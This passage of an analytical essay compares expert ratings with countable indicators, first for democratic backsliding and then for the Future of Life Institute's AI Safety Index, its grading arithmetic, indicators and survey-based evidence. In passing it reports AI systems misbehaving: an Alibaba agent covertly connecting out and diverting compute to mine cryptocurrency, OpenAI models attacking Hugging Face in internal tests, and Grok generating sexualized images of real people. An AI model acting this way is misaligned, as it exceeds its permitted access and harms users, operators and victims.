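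Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether experts had gone back and lowered their old scores, as V-Dem allows. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed any score since 2019, and the changes weren't systematically pessimistic. But this test can't detect experts who would create a false decline by leaving their old scores alone and judging only the new years more strictly. An expert who applied a stricter standard to every year would leave the trend intact.

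Freedom House uses rules of evidence to limit the influence of analysts' mood. To change a score, analysts must point to specific events, or to the end point of a gradual change, and show a real effect. These rules make it hard to lower a score on a vague impression, but analysts who expect trouble may still look harder for events that qualify.

In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) found that the most involved experts are not the most pessimistic about democracy. They used 19 waves of surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group that has surveyed American political scientists since 2017. Frequent and infrequent respondents gave American democracy similar ratings. In October 2022, experts who didn't use Twitter rated it 65 on a 100-point scale, those who posted about democracy at least weekly rated it 66, and other users rated it 68. Political scientists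 whom V-Dem had invited to work as coders gave higher ratings than the rest for 12 of 13 countries. Experts also rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did.

This is good evidence that V-Dem doesn't attract unusually gloomy people. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the whole profession has become gloomier. The surveys also began only after the supposed drift had started.

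In the same surveys, experts had estimated the chances of 69 events that would be bad for American democracy, and these forecasts can be compared with what happened. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little reports that the average estimate was about 45%, while only 22% of the events occurred. Specialists in American politics exaggerated less, as did those who had answered at least ten surveys. The experts were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of 40 events that the median expert thought less than 50% likely, only one happened, compared with 13 of the 16 rated 75% or higher. Experts who exaggerate future dangers may still judge the present fairly, and a constant level of pessimism wouldn't produce a downward trend in their ratings.

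### V-Dem's experiment on its own experts

V-Dem has since tested directly whether pessimism about the world lowers experts' opinions of their own countries. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about 20% of those eligible, and preregistered their main analyses. They found that 88% believed global democracy had declined over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country, but either view could influence the other, since an expert whose country is in trouble may assume that other countries are too.

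To separate the two, the researchers randomly chose about half the experts to answer the question about the world first. On a scale where 0 is a substantial decline, 0.5 is no change and 1 is a substantial increase, this group rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance. The survey also asked about trends in local restaurant quality, a topic unrelated to democracy. Answering the global question first lowered the average restaurant rating from 0.71 to 0.63, a statistically significant drop.

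Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can keep a general mood from affecting judgments in their own field. That may be right, but the confidence interval for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. The experimental treatment was also weak, because putting one question first only reminds experts of something most of them already believe. It can't undo any effect that ten years of headlines had on the comparison group.

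The researchers then compared the survey answers with how much each expert's V-Dem ratings on indicators of liberal democracy had changed since 2012, adjusting for differences between countries. That change differed by 0.09 between experts with the most pessimistic and the most optimistic views of the world, and by 0.16 between those with the most pessimistic and the most optimistic views of their own country. The researchers conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most.

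The effect is small, but so is the decline it might explain. The experts' average answer about the world was 0.18, which is 0.32 below "no change". Multiplying that gap by the effect of 0.09 gives about 0.03, which is also about how far their scores on these indicators had fallen on average. If the correlation were entirely causal, pessimism could account for roughly the whole decline in this sample. Much of the correlation probably isn't causal, because experts may generalize from their own country to the world. Still, drift could explain more of the decline than the study's conclusion suggests.

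### Predicting expert scores from observable facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, looked for changes in experts' standards without questioning any experts. They collected 26 observable facts about each country and year, such as vote shares, turnover and suffrage. They trained a random forest (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees) to predict expert-based scores from those facts, using only years before 2000, when hardly anyone was talking about backsliding. They then used the model to predict scores for later years and compared the predictions with the actual scores. The predictions estimate how experts would have scored those later years by their pre-2000 standards.

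They did this for V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity, an older rating with data up to 2018. The figures below are global averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating | Actual score, peak | Actual score, latest | Predicted score, peak | Predicted score, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (electoral democracy) | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 (2022) | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 |
| Polity | 0.710 (2015) | 0.705 (2018) | 0.710 (2016) | 0.688 |
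| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 (2022) | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 |

All three sets of predictions fall slightly after 2016 or 2017, though the researchers describe the change as tiny and, for V-Dem, within the margin of error. V-Dem's actual score for 2022 is 0.048 below the prediction, and Freedom House's is 0.115 below. The Freedom House gap becomes large only after 2005, around the time the organization reworded several questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that these changes caused the gap, and conclude that Freedom House's scores probably do not reliably measure change over time. If they are right, a rating can drift because its publisher changes how it produces the scores, even if the experts' mood stays the same.

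The method is less reliable if leaders have become subtler, because it assumes that observable facts and hidden conduct are still related as they were before 2000. If governments have learned to control the press without changing election results, the predictions will be too high even though the experts' standards haven't changed. Weitzel and colleagues answer that serious damage to the press should eventually help the ruling party at the polls, which is close to Little and Meng's own argument. They also state that their method tests whether a rating is consistent over time, not whether it is valid.

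### What both sides accept

Little and Meng closed the exchange with *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, which sets out the common ground. No one in the exchange disputes that measures of electoral competition have held steady. Everyone agrees that some countries have become less democratic, and the differences between the global trends are small. Little and Meng accept the criticism that their counts measure only part of democracy and that more data on civil liberties might reveal substantial decline. They welcome the replies' tests for bias but note that none directly tests whether experts' standards have changed over time. They think both explanations may be partly true.

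The two sides still disagree about which countries to study, how broadly to define democracy, how far to rely on expert judgment, and how much evidence a claim of global decline requires, and better data can't settle the question of definition. The most likely explanation of the evidence so far is that civil liberties have declined modestly and changing standards have somewhat exaggerated the decline, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

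### When a flat count is good evidence

The dispute suggests a general argument about countable indicators:

1. A count made by fixed rules doesn't depend on the mood of the person counting.
2. It records only the kinds of events that someone chose to include.
3. Conduct can get worse in ways that leave those events unchanged.
4. So a flat count is good evidence that conduct hasn't worsened only if it covers the main ways in which conduct could worsen.

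Counting events involves some judgment. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, two coders agreed on 83% of cases on average, but on only 58% for the worst item. Still, alarming news is much less likely to affect whether a coder records a lost election than whether an expert calls the election fair.

A reliable count can still lack validity. Knutsen and colleagues point out that everyone would agree on which countries have "Democratic" in their official names, but that list would include North Korea. The philosopher Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, separates three meanings of "objective": a detached observer, a reliable method, and an account that gets the world right. A count can be objective in the first two senses but not the third.

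To show that a count covers enough bad conduct, researchers need an argument, separate from the count, about how that conduct would show up. Little and Meng, for example, claim that abuses should help leaders win elections. Gorokhovskaia objects that attacks on rights do damage even when the leader loses, and cites the violence in Brazil after President Jair Bolsonaro's defeat in 2022.

Expert ratings can cover anything an expert notices, but a fall in the ratings is good evidence of democratic decline only if the experts' standards have stayed the same. Replacing the experts with AI doesn't solve this problem. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García asked two 2024 language models V-Dem's questions about 171 countries. GPT-4o gave lower average scores than the experts for about 80% of countries, and Llama-3.1 gave higher ones for 97%.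 A publisher that used the same model every year might keep its bias constant, but switching to a newer model could shift every score at once.

### A parallel dispute about AI developers

Suppose expert grades for AI developers fell for five years while the number of companies publishing safety frameworks, releasing system cards and naming outside testers held steady. Some people would attribute the drop to reviewers having read five years of alarming news. Others would say that companies had cut testers' access from three weeks to three days and put less in their system cards, neither of which would change the counts. Yes-or-no indicators would make this dispute likely, because a company that gets full marks for publishing any system card can make its cards much worse without losing a point.

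A similar dispute about AI developers' safety would be harder to resolve than the one about democracy. Little and Meng can ask why leaders who cheat more skillfully don't win more elections, because elections are frequent and their results are public. AI has no equally regular event that would expose careless testing.

Rising standards might also be justified. Tests that were adequate for a model that could only write essays are not adequate for one that can break into computer systems. A panel that lowers a company's grade for running the same tests on a more dangerous model has changed its standard. That change is right if the grade is meant to show whether the company does enough, but an error if it is meant to show how much the company does. Unless the publisher specifies which it is grading, readers can't tell whether a falling grade means less effort or more danger.

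## The AI Safety Index: grades from a panel of experts

Among the main ratings of AI developers, the AI Safety Index relies most heavily on expert judgment. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions since late 2024 and wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, includes the evidence file, so outsiders can reconstruct much of how the panel reached its grades.

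### How the panel arrives at a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies partly from the April 11, 2026 standings on Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. They also made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. DeepSeek stayed in for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten at the time.

The staff then gathered evidence, most of it public, on 37 indicators in six domains. To fill gaps, they emailed every company a survey on April 20 about matters that companies seldom publish, such as whistleblowing rules and the terms they offer outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The staff stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and sent it to the reviewers the same day.

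The seven reviewers were all volunteers. Six were academics, and the other was the founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise. For each domain, they received a sheet with a column for each company and a row for each indicator, along with notes on the relevant laws. They entered one letter grade per company at the bottom of the sheet. They did not grade individual indicators, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each one.

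The sheets also describe what each letter means. In risk assessment, an A requires "comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations" and an F means no credible assessment. A company that repeats last year's tests can get a lower grade as the state of the art advances, even though the Institute calls these standards absolute. An A also requires that there be no potential for serious harm, so a reviewer who thinks a company has tested a very dangerous model very well has no obvious letter to give it.

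### From letters to a score

The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. The last column below shows the average of the six published letter grades.

| Company | Published score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of letters |
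|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 |
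| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 |

For Anthropic, the arithmetic is

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55,

which is 0.11 below its published score. The published score is higher for all nine companies, and rounding is the likely reason. The Institute seems to round every average down to the next letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it got the C+. If the domain letters came about in the same way, each of them hides part of the average behind it.

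Rounding down is a legitimate choice, but it affects the headline findings. Rounding to the nearest letter would move six of the nine companies up a step. Anthropic would have a B-, and only Mistral would fail, so the Institute's finding that one company each from the United States, China and Europe received a failing grade would no longer hold.

Small differences between companies also mean very little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the Index gives its grade as C+ in one passage and C in the tables. Z.ai beats Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, although the average of the published letter grades puts Alibaba Cloud ahead. If one of four reviewers in a domain had graded a company a full letter higher, its domain average would have risen by 0.25 and its overall score by 0.04, enough to reverse either result. The 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much more reliable, because several reviewers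 would have had to grade several domains differently to close it.

### What the 37 indicators record

The indicators divide roughly as follows:

| Domain | Commitment-based | Behavior-based | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 6 | 0 |
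| Total | 12 | 20 | 5 |

Several of these indicators could fit in another category. The one on internal monitoring, for example, covers both systems that companies already run and systems they have only planned. None of the 37 indicators is perception-based, and opinion enters the Index only when the reviewers assign grades. The closest to a perception-based indicator is the one on whether employees feel safe reporting concerns, but it is based on past incidents and leaders' behavior, not a staff survey.

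About eight of the 20 behavior-based indicators record that a company published or said something, such as the instructions it gives its chatbot or its leaders' warnings about AI. The other 12 or so cover actions such as running dangerous-capability tests, paying outsiders to find flaws, and supplying armed forces.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the score, so an indicator can count for more in a domain that has fewer of them. If reviewers weighed all the indicators within a domain equally, behavior would make up 51% of the overall score, commitments 40% and outcomes 9%. Commitments are only 12 of the 37 indicators (32%). Their share of the score would be higher mainly because the four indicators on safety frameworks, which the Institute borrows from SaferAI, together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

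That is a large share to give commitments when the rating's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, calls them an unreliable proxy for practice. The institute based that conclusion on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' reassuring public messages didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying. So the finding is mostly about rhetoric and doesn't establish that companies skip the tests their frameworks require. Reviewers can also discount promises they don't believe, and they criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. But readers can't tell from the published grades how much any reviewer discounted such promises.

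Some indicators don't help readers choose between companies because every company got the same result. The Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies under the indicator for whether independent experts had reviewed a company's own safety evaluations. No company reported a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm) for the model under review, though Anthropic had run such trials for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. These results are still useful for judging whether the industry does enough.

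The outcome evidence is also limited. Four of the five outcome indicators are benchmark collections, and Meta's model Muse Spark had no scores on any of them. Meta's only outcome evidence therefore came from the fifth indicator, which covers major incidents.

The file's sheets can also cover different models from the same company. For xAI, they use Grok 4.1 for risk assessment, Grok 4.2 for privacy and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks. Anthropic's risk assessment sheet covers Opus 4.7, although the company already had a more capable model, Mythos Preview. That choice suits customers, who could use Opus 4.7, better than it suits anyone worried about the most dangerous system a company has built.

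### Credit for cooperating and for agreeing

One of the 37 indicators records whether a company answered the Institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed the Institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed, but none of those three companies' leaders did.

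Two more indicators come close to rewarding agreement with the Institute's outlook. One covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company's leaders warn about catastrophic risks from AI, and the other covers the company's positions on AI safety laws. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, thinks such warnings are often "distraction tactics", a view that can only hurt his company on the first indicator.

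Lobbying belongs in a safety rating because a company that fights a law requiring outside audits is acting to reduce scrutiny of itself, whatever its leaders believe. The case for including public warnings is weaker, though a company that knows of a danger and keeps quiet about it deserves a lower grade. The superintelligence statement is the hardest indicator to defend, because a company can test its models carefully while opposing a ban, or do very little about safety while its chief executive supports one. Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F for existential safety, so the signature seems to have had little influence on the reviewers.

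With equal weights, each of these indicators makes up a sixtieth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on one would add 0.07 points, and doing so on both the survey and the statement would add 0.13. That couldn't lift a company from the bottom group to the top, but it is 13 times the gap in overall score between Z.ai, which did both, and Alibaba Cloud, which did neither.

Answering the survey may affect a company's rank far more through the other indicators. The five companies that answered all rank above the four that didn't. If answering were unrelated to rank, this split would happen one time in 126.

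There are probably two reasons for this. Companies with better practices have more to report and less reason to stay silent. Survey answers also give reviewers something to reward. For example, the staff found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring its models during internal use, but Z.ai wrote in the survey that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days and watches for suspicious outputs. Nobody outside the company has checked this. Reviewers can't tell whether Alibaba Cloud does the same or does nothing.

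The file seems to contain a mix-up between these two companies. Alibaba Cloud's entry on incidents includes survey answers about emergency drills and tested procedures for withdrawing a model, but Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey. The answers probably belong to Z.ai, which the Institute praises elsewhere for its incident response. If reviewers credited the wrong company, the mistake alone could have affected a gap of 0.01.

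The Institute could fix most of this easily. It could publish companies' responses to its survey and the signatures on its statement next to the grades without counting them, and it could calculate a second set of scores from public evidence alone. The difference between the two sets would show how much a company gains by answering the survey.

### Testing the grades for a halo

The domain grades rise and fall together, as they would if a general impression of each company influenced the reviewers' judgments. With the letters converted to numbers, the average correlation across all pairs of domains is 0.85 for the nine companies. Among the top four companies, none has a higher grade in any domain than a company ranked above it.

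Grades for current harms correlate least with grades in the other domains. Their average correlation with the other five is 0.72, while those five average 0.92 with one another. The gap is much wider without the three leading companies. The remaining six all got an F for existential safety, so that domain can't be correlated with anything. Risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing still average 0.81 with one another, but current harms averages only 0.08 with them.

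Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment, which is some evidence against a strong halo effect. If reviewers' overall opinion of a company had decided every grade, the two grades would presumably have been closer. Current harms is the domain with the most hard numbers from outside the companies, which leaves less room for a general impression to affect the grade.

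The other domains probably agree with one another largely because they draw on the same kind of material. A company that publishes a detailed system card, a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy earns more credit in all of them than a company that publishes nothing. A reviewer with no feelings about either company would produce the same pattern, so the overall score is partly a measure of documentation.

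Real quality could also produce this pattern, since a company whose leaders care about safety will tend to test more, write better policies and support more outside research. Money alone doesn't explain it, because Meta and Alibaba are among the world's largest technology companies and score far below Anthropic.

These correlations are rough because they use rounded letter grades from nine companies. Of the 54 domain grades, 18 are Fs, which hides any differences among the companies at the bottom. The second comparison covers only six companies, so one changed grade could shift the result noticeably.

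Uneven attention can also hurt well-known companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed the Index's military-use indicator only for Anthropic, because of its Pentagon work and a reported link between its model Claude and a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link. But xAI and Mistral also seek defense work, and Mistral's chief executive has said that choices about how customers deploy its models "are not our business". The reviewers may have had more to read about Anthropic. A halo effect in Anthropic's favor would not produce this extra scrutiny.

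A much better test is possible with the individual grades, which the Institute keeps confidential. For each company and domain, take one reviewer's grade and subtract the average of everyone who graded it:

deviation = reviewer's grade − average grade for that company and domain.

Subtracting the average removes whatever the reviewers agree on, including real quality. If reviewers who are generous to a company in one domain are also generous to it in the others, their general opinion of the company is probably affecting their grades. The Institute could run this test and publish the result without identifying anyone. The test wouldn't detect a halo that all the reviewers share. Detecting that would require reviewers who don't know which company they are grading, but the evidence is so specific that hiding the names would hardly help.

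### Which companies moved, and why

The Institute has changed its list of companies, from six in the first edition to nine in the latest. Z.ai appeared in the first two editions under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
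| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Anthropic has had the highest grade in every edition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved over the first three editions and then stopped improving. The grades for Z.ai and DeepSeek have each changed direction in less than two years, which seems more likely to result from reviewers having little information than from changes in the companies' safety work. When information is scarce, grades depend heavily on how reviewers treat the gaps, and the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers disagreed about this. In governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

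The last two editions are the easiest to compare. The Institute kept 35 indicators and added two under current harms, one on major safety incidents and how the company responded, and one on military use. The panel stayed largely the same, with Robert Trager of Oxford as a new member. Changes to the panel or the indicators alone are therefore unlikely to explain a big change in a company's grade, though either could explain a small one.

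xAI had the clearest fall. Assuming that the Institute also rounded down in the Winter edition, a D meant at least 1.00, so xAI has lost at least 0.35 points. That equals at least 2.1 grade points spread over six domains. Part of the cause was plainly what its product did: in January 2026 its chatbot Grok generated sexualized images of real people, including children, on a large scale. The new incidents indicator also gave reviewers a specific place to count this. But current harms alone could explain the whole fall only if xAI had earned a C or better in that domain before. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. Its conduct, the indicators and its cooperation all got worse for xAI at once, and the published grades can't separate them.

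Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but its score improved by at most 0.32 points, from a D to 1.32, and both companies between it and the top three have since fallen. Meta did change its documents, and perhaps its conduct. In April 2026 it published a new framework that covers loss of control over AI, and it released a detailed safety report on Muse Spark. Reviewers credited its threat modeling, which means working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster.

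OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C may not be meaningful. Its score is only 0.02 below the C+ cutoff, so it may have dropped by as little as 0.02.

Even with a stable panel and indicators, the reviewers' standards may have risen. They read the 2026 file after Mythos had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and after families had filed more lawsuits over deaths they blamed on chatbots. The Institute could measure any such change by adding a few company files from an old edition to the new one and having the panel regrade them.

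### The case for a panel

The Institute acknowledges gaps in its evidence. Companies control what they disclose, so reviewers often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency. The Index doesn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. The Institute also acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes consistency harder. These are serious weaknesses, as is the reliance on unverified company claims, but a checklist based on the same evidence would share most of them.

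A panel can notice when one piece of evidence changes the meaning of another, which a checklist may miss. Meta's whistleblowing policy looks reasonable on paper, and a checklist would give it decent marks. The reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it, and because of other cases of suppressed dissent. Deciding that this conduct undermines the policy takes judgment, because it is hard to write a rule in advance that covers every such case.

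Incidents are another example. During training, an experimental AI agent at Alibaba opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught it, and its researchers described the episode in a paper. A simple count of incidents would penalize Alibaba for this and reward a company that hid a similar incident. The reviewers noted the incident and gave Alibaba credit for handling it properly.

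Experts can also grade companies against an absolute standard, which can show that even the top-ranked companies fall short. Anthropic and OpenAI share the best grade for existential safety, but that grade is only a D+ because the reviewers thought that neither had a credible plan for controlling the systems it wants to build.

The reviewers' own views probably contribute to the low grades. One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the Index. If the panel is too severe with every company, the grades are too low but the ranking is still right. The ranking is distorted only if the panel is harsher toward companies that dismiss its concerns. This bias is most worrying for Mistral, whose leaders are the most dismissive. But Mistral's model also had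 the worst average of any tested on each of the four benchmark collections, which the reviewers' opinions couldn't affect.

Reviewers also bring knowledge that the staff missed. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's AI transparency law. The evidence file lists OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill, although it also quotes a letter in which the company urged California not to add its own layer of rules. The reviewers may have read that letter as opposition, or they may have remembered something that isn't in the file. Experts who can correct the file are useful, but relying on their outside knowledge means that a reader who checks every entry may still not find the reason for a grade.

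## Surveys of outside experts and of a company's own staff

The documents behind most AI ratings leave out what only a company's insiders know. A company may publish its whistleblowing policy, for example, but interviews with current and former insiders, cited in *Call on AI Companies*, suggest that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that OpenAI had a history of safety-driven resignations, but that no whistleblowing or retaliation cases had become public since that summer. Staff may have had nothing to report or been afraid to speak up. A survey could help show which, if it reached people who knew and were willing to say.

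### Outside experts can supply criteria

In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, invited 92 experts to take a survey about AI developers. The results, published in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), cover 51 responses, 25 of them from staff at AI companies. Respondents rated 50 statements about what developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and a majority agreed with every statement but one. Testing models for dangerous abilities and commissioning outside audits each had 98% support. Notifying other developers before releasing a powerful model had the lowest average rating, 0.4.

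The survey had no questions about whether companies followed any of these practices. Schuett and colleagues thought it unlikely that companies followed all of them well enough, but that was their own judgment.

Such a survey is still useful to raters because it gives them criteria that people inside and outside the industry accept. A company can't easily dismiss outside audits as a campaigner's demand when industry staff endorsed them too. But the industry respondents may represent only a narrow part of the industry. Of the 33 respondents named in Schuett and colleagues' summary, *New Survey* (2023), 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI.

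The results are less useful for deciding how much each criterion should count. Nearly every statement got support, and the researchers suspect this was partly because the statements were so abstract. For example, a company could satisfy "commission third-party model audits" by giving an auditor two days of access. Priorities have also changed since 2023. The statement that companies should treat internal use of a model much like a public release ranked 45th of the 50. It would probably rank much higher now that OpenAI's models have attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

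No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a defined group of experts to rate named AI companies on safety. Expert surveys usually cover the technology instead, as in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The closest thing to a rating is a poll on SciPinion, a website that surveys scientists, which drew 229 answers on which AI company they trusted. Most of their reasons concerned ease of use, accuracy or familiarity. One person chose Google "probably because i use them a lot". Another gave a reason based on conduct, choosing Anthropic because it had rejected a US government proposal that OpenAI then accepted.

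The lack of such a survey probably matters little, because most outside experts would be judging conduct they had never seen, as the specialists who misjudged bribery in Africa were.

### What nuclear plant workers knew

A company's employees see its work directly. Researchers have surveyed employees in several hazardous industries about their perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices, known as "safety climate", and compared the answers with accidents or inspections. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports such a comparison for 97% of American nuclear power plants.

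In summer 2010 the survey team used the plants' staff lists to invite about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. About 48% responded, giving usable answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites. They used a seven-point scale to rate statements about, for example, whether safety took priority over production goals and whether they were afraid to report their own mistakes. They could also answer that they had no opportunity to observe something.

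The researchers then correlated each site's average score with 11 measures of performance, for the same year and the next. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
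| Inspection findings tied to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings tied to human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings tied to how the site finds and fixes problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring problems that worried the regulator | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
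| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures aren't fully independent of the survey, since unhappy workers may both give low scores and complain to the regulator. But emergency shutdowns and chemical impurities don't depend on how workers feel, and they show the same pattern.

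The relationship is modest, though. If two measures follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of size r, the chance that the better-scoring of two random sites also performs better is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The significant correlations range from 0.26 to 0.45, which corresponds to a 58% to 65% chance of correctly picking the safer of two companies, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A staff survey alone is therefore a poor way to decide which of two similar companies is safer.

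Employees' answers about their workplace also seem to be more useful than their answers about themselves. People gave an average of 6.54 out of 7 to statements about their own responsibility for safety, and those answers predicted little. Answers about whether colleagues questioned things and promptly reported problems were much better predictors.

### Whether opinions predict accidents or follow them

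A site that has just had a bad year may get low survey scores because of it. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish cause, and they didn't test whether the survey predicted 2011 results any better than the 2010 record would have.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies according to whether safety climate or injuries were measured first. Across 11 results, a group's safety climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries. Across 10 results, injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with the group's later climate. The researchers call this difference very small, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the link probably runs in both directions. An earlier analysis by Sharon Clarke had found a stronger link from climate to later injuries, but it mixed results for individuals with results for groups.

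The correlation between climate and later injuries varied a lot between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimate that its true value could fall anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a climate survey would predict nothing. Perceptions of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more consistently, with an average correlation of −0.30 and a range of −0.41 to −0.18. Predictions were also weaker when studies counted injuries over longer periods. An AI company can replace its models and reorganize its safety team within a year, so a survey of its staff would probably go out of date quickly.

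Many questionnaires also asked how dangerous the job was. Beus and colleagues exclude this question from safety climate because a job like offshore drilling is risky even under excellent managers. Including it inflated the correlation between safety climate and past injuries.

Surveys of AI staff could easily make the same mistake. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That is his estimate of how dangerous the technology is. Another company's staff could be calmer because their employer is more careful, or because they have thought less about the danger. Instead of asking staff how frightened they are, it would be useful to ask whether managers have ever delayed a release because of a test result.

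### What made the workers' answers informative

The nuclear workers could observe much of what they were rating, and their managers didn't choose who was surveyed. The workers probably also had some protection, since each site's score averaged 46 people's answers. Morrow and colleagues don't say whether the survey guaranteed anonymity, but there is good reason to want it. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or the loss of bonuses.

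The number of respondents matters more than it might seem. From the statistics that Morrow and colleagues report, only about 6% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between sites. The rest came from differences between people at the same site, or from noise. The reliability of an average of n people's answers is then

0.056n / (1 + 0.056(n − 1)).

On this scale, 1 would mean that the average reflects only real differences in opinion between sites, and 0 that it reflects only who happened to answer. The score is 0.06 for one worker, 0.23 for five, and 0.73 for 46. AI companies may differ from one another more than nuclear plants under a single regulator do, in which case fewer people would be enough. Even so, one resignation letter is very weak evidence of how a company's staff as a whole see the company, however well informed the writer is.

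### Whether AI companies' staff meet these conditions

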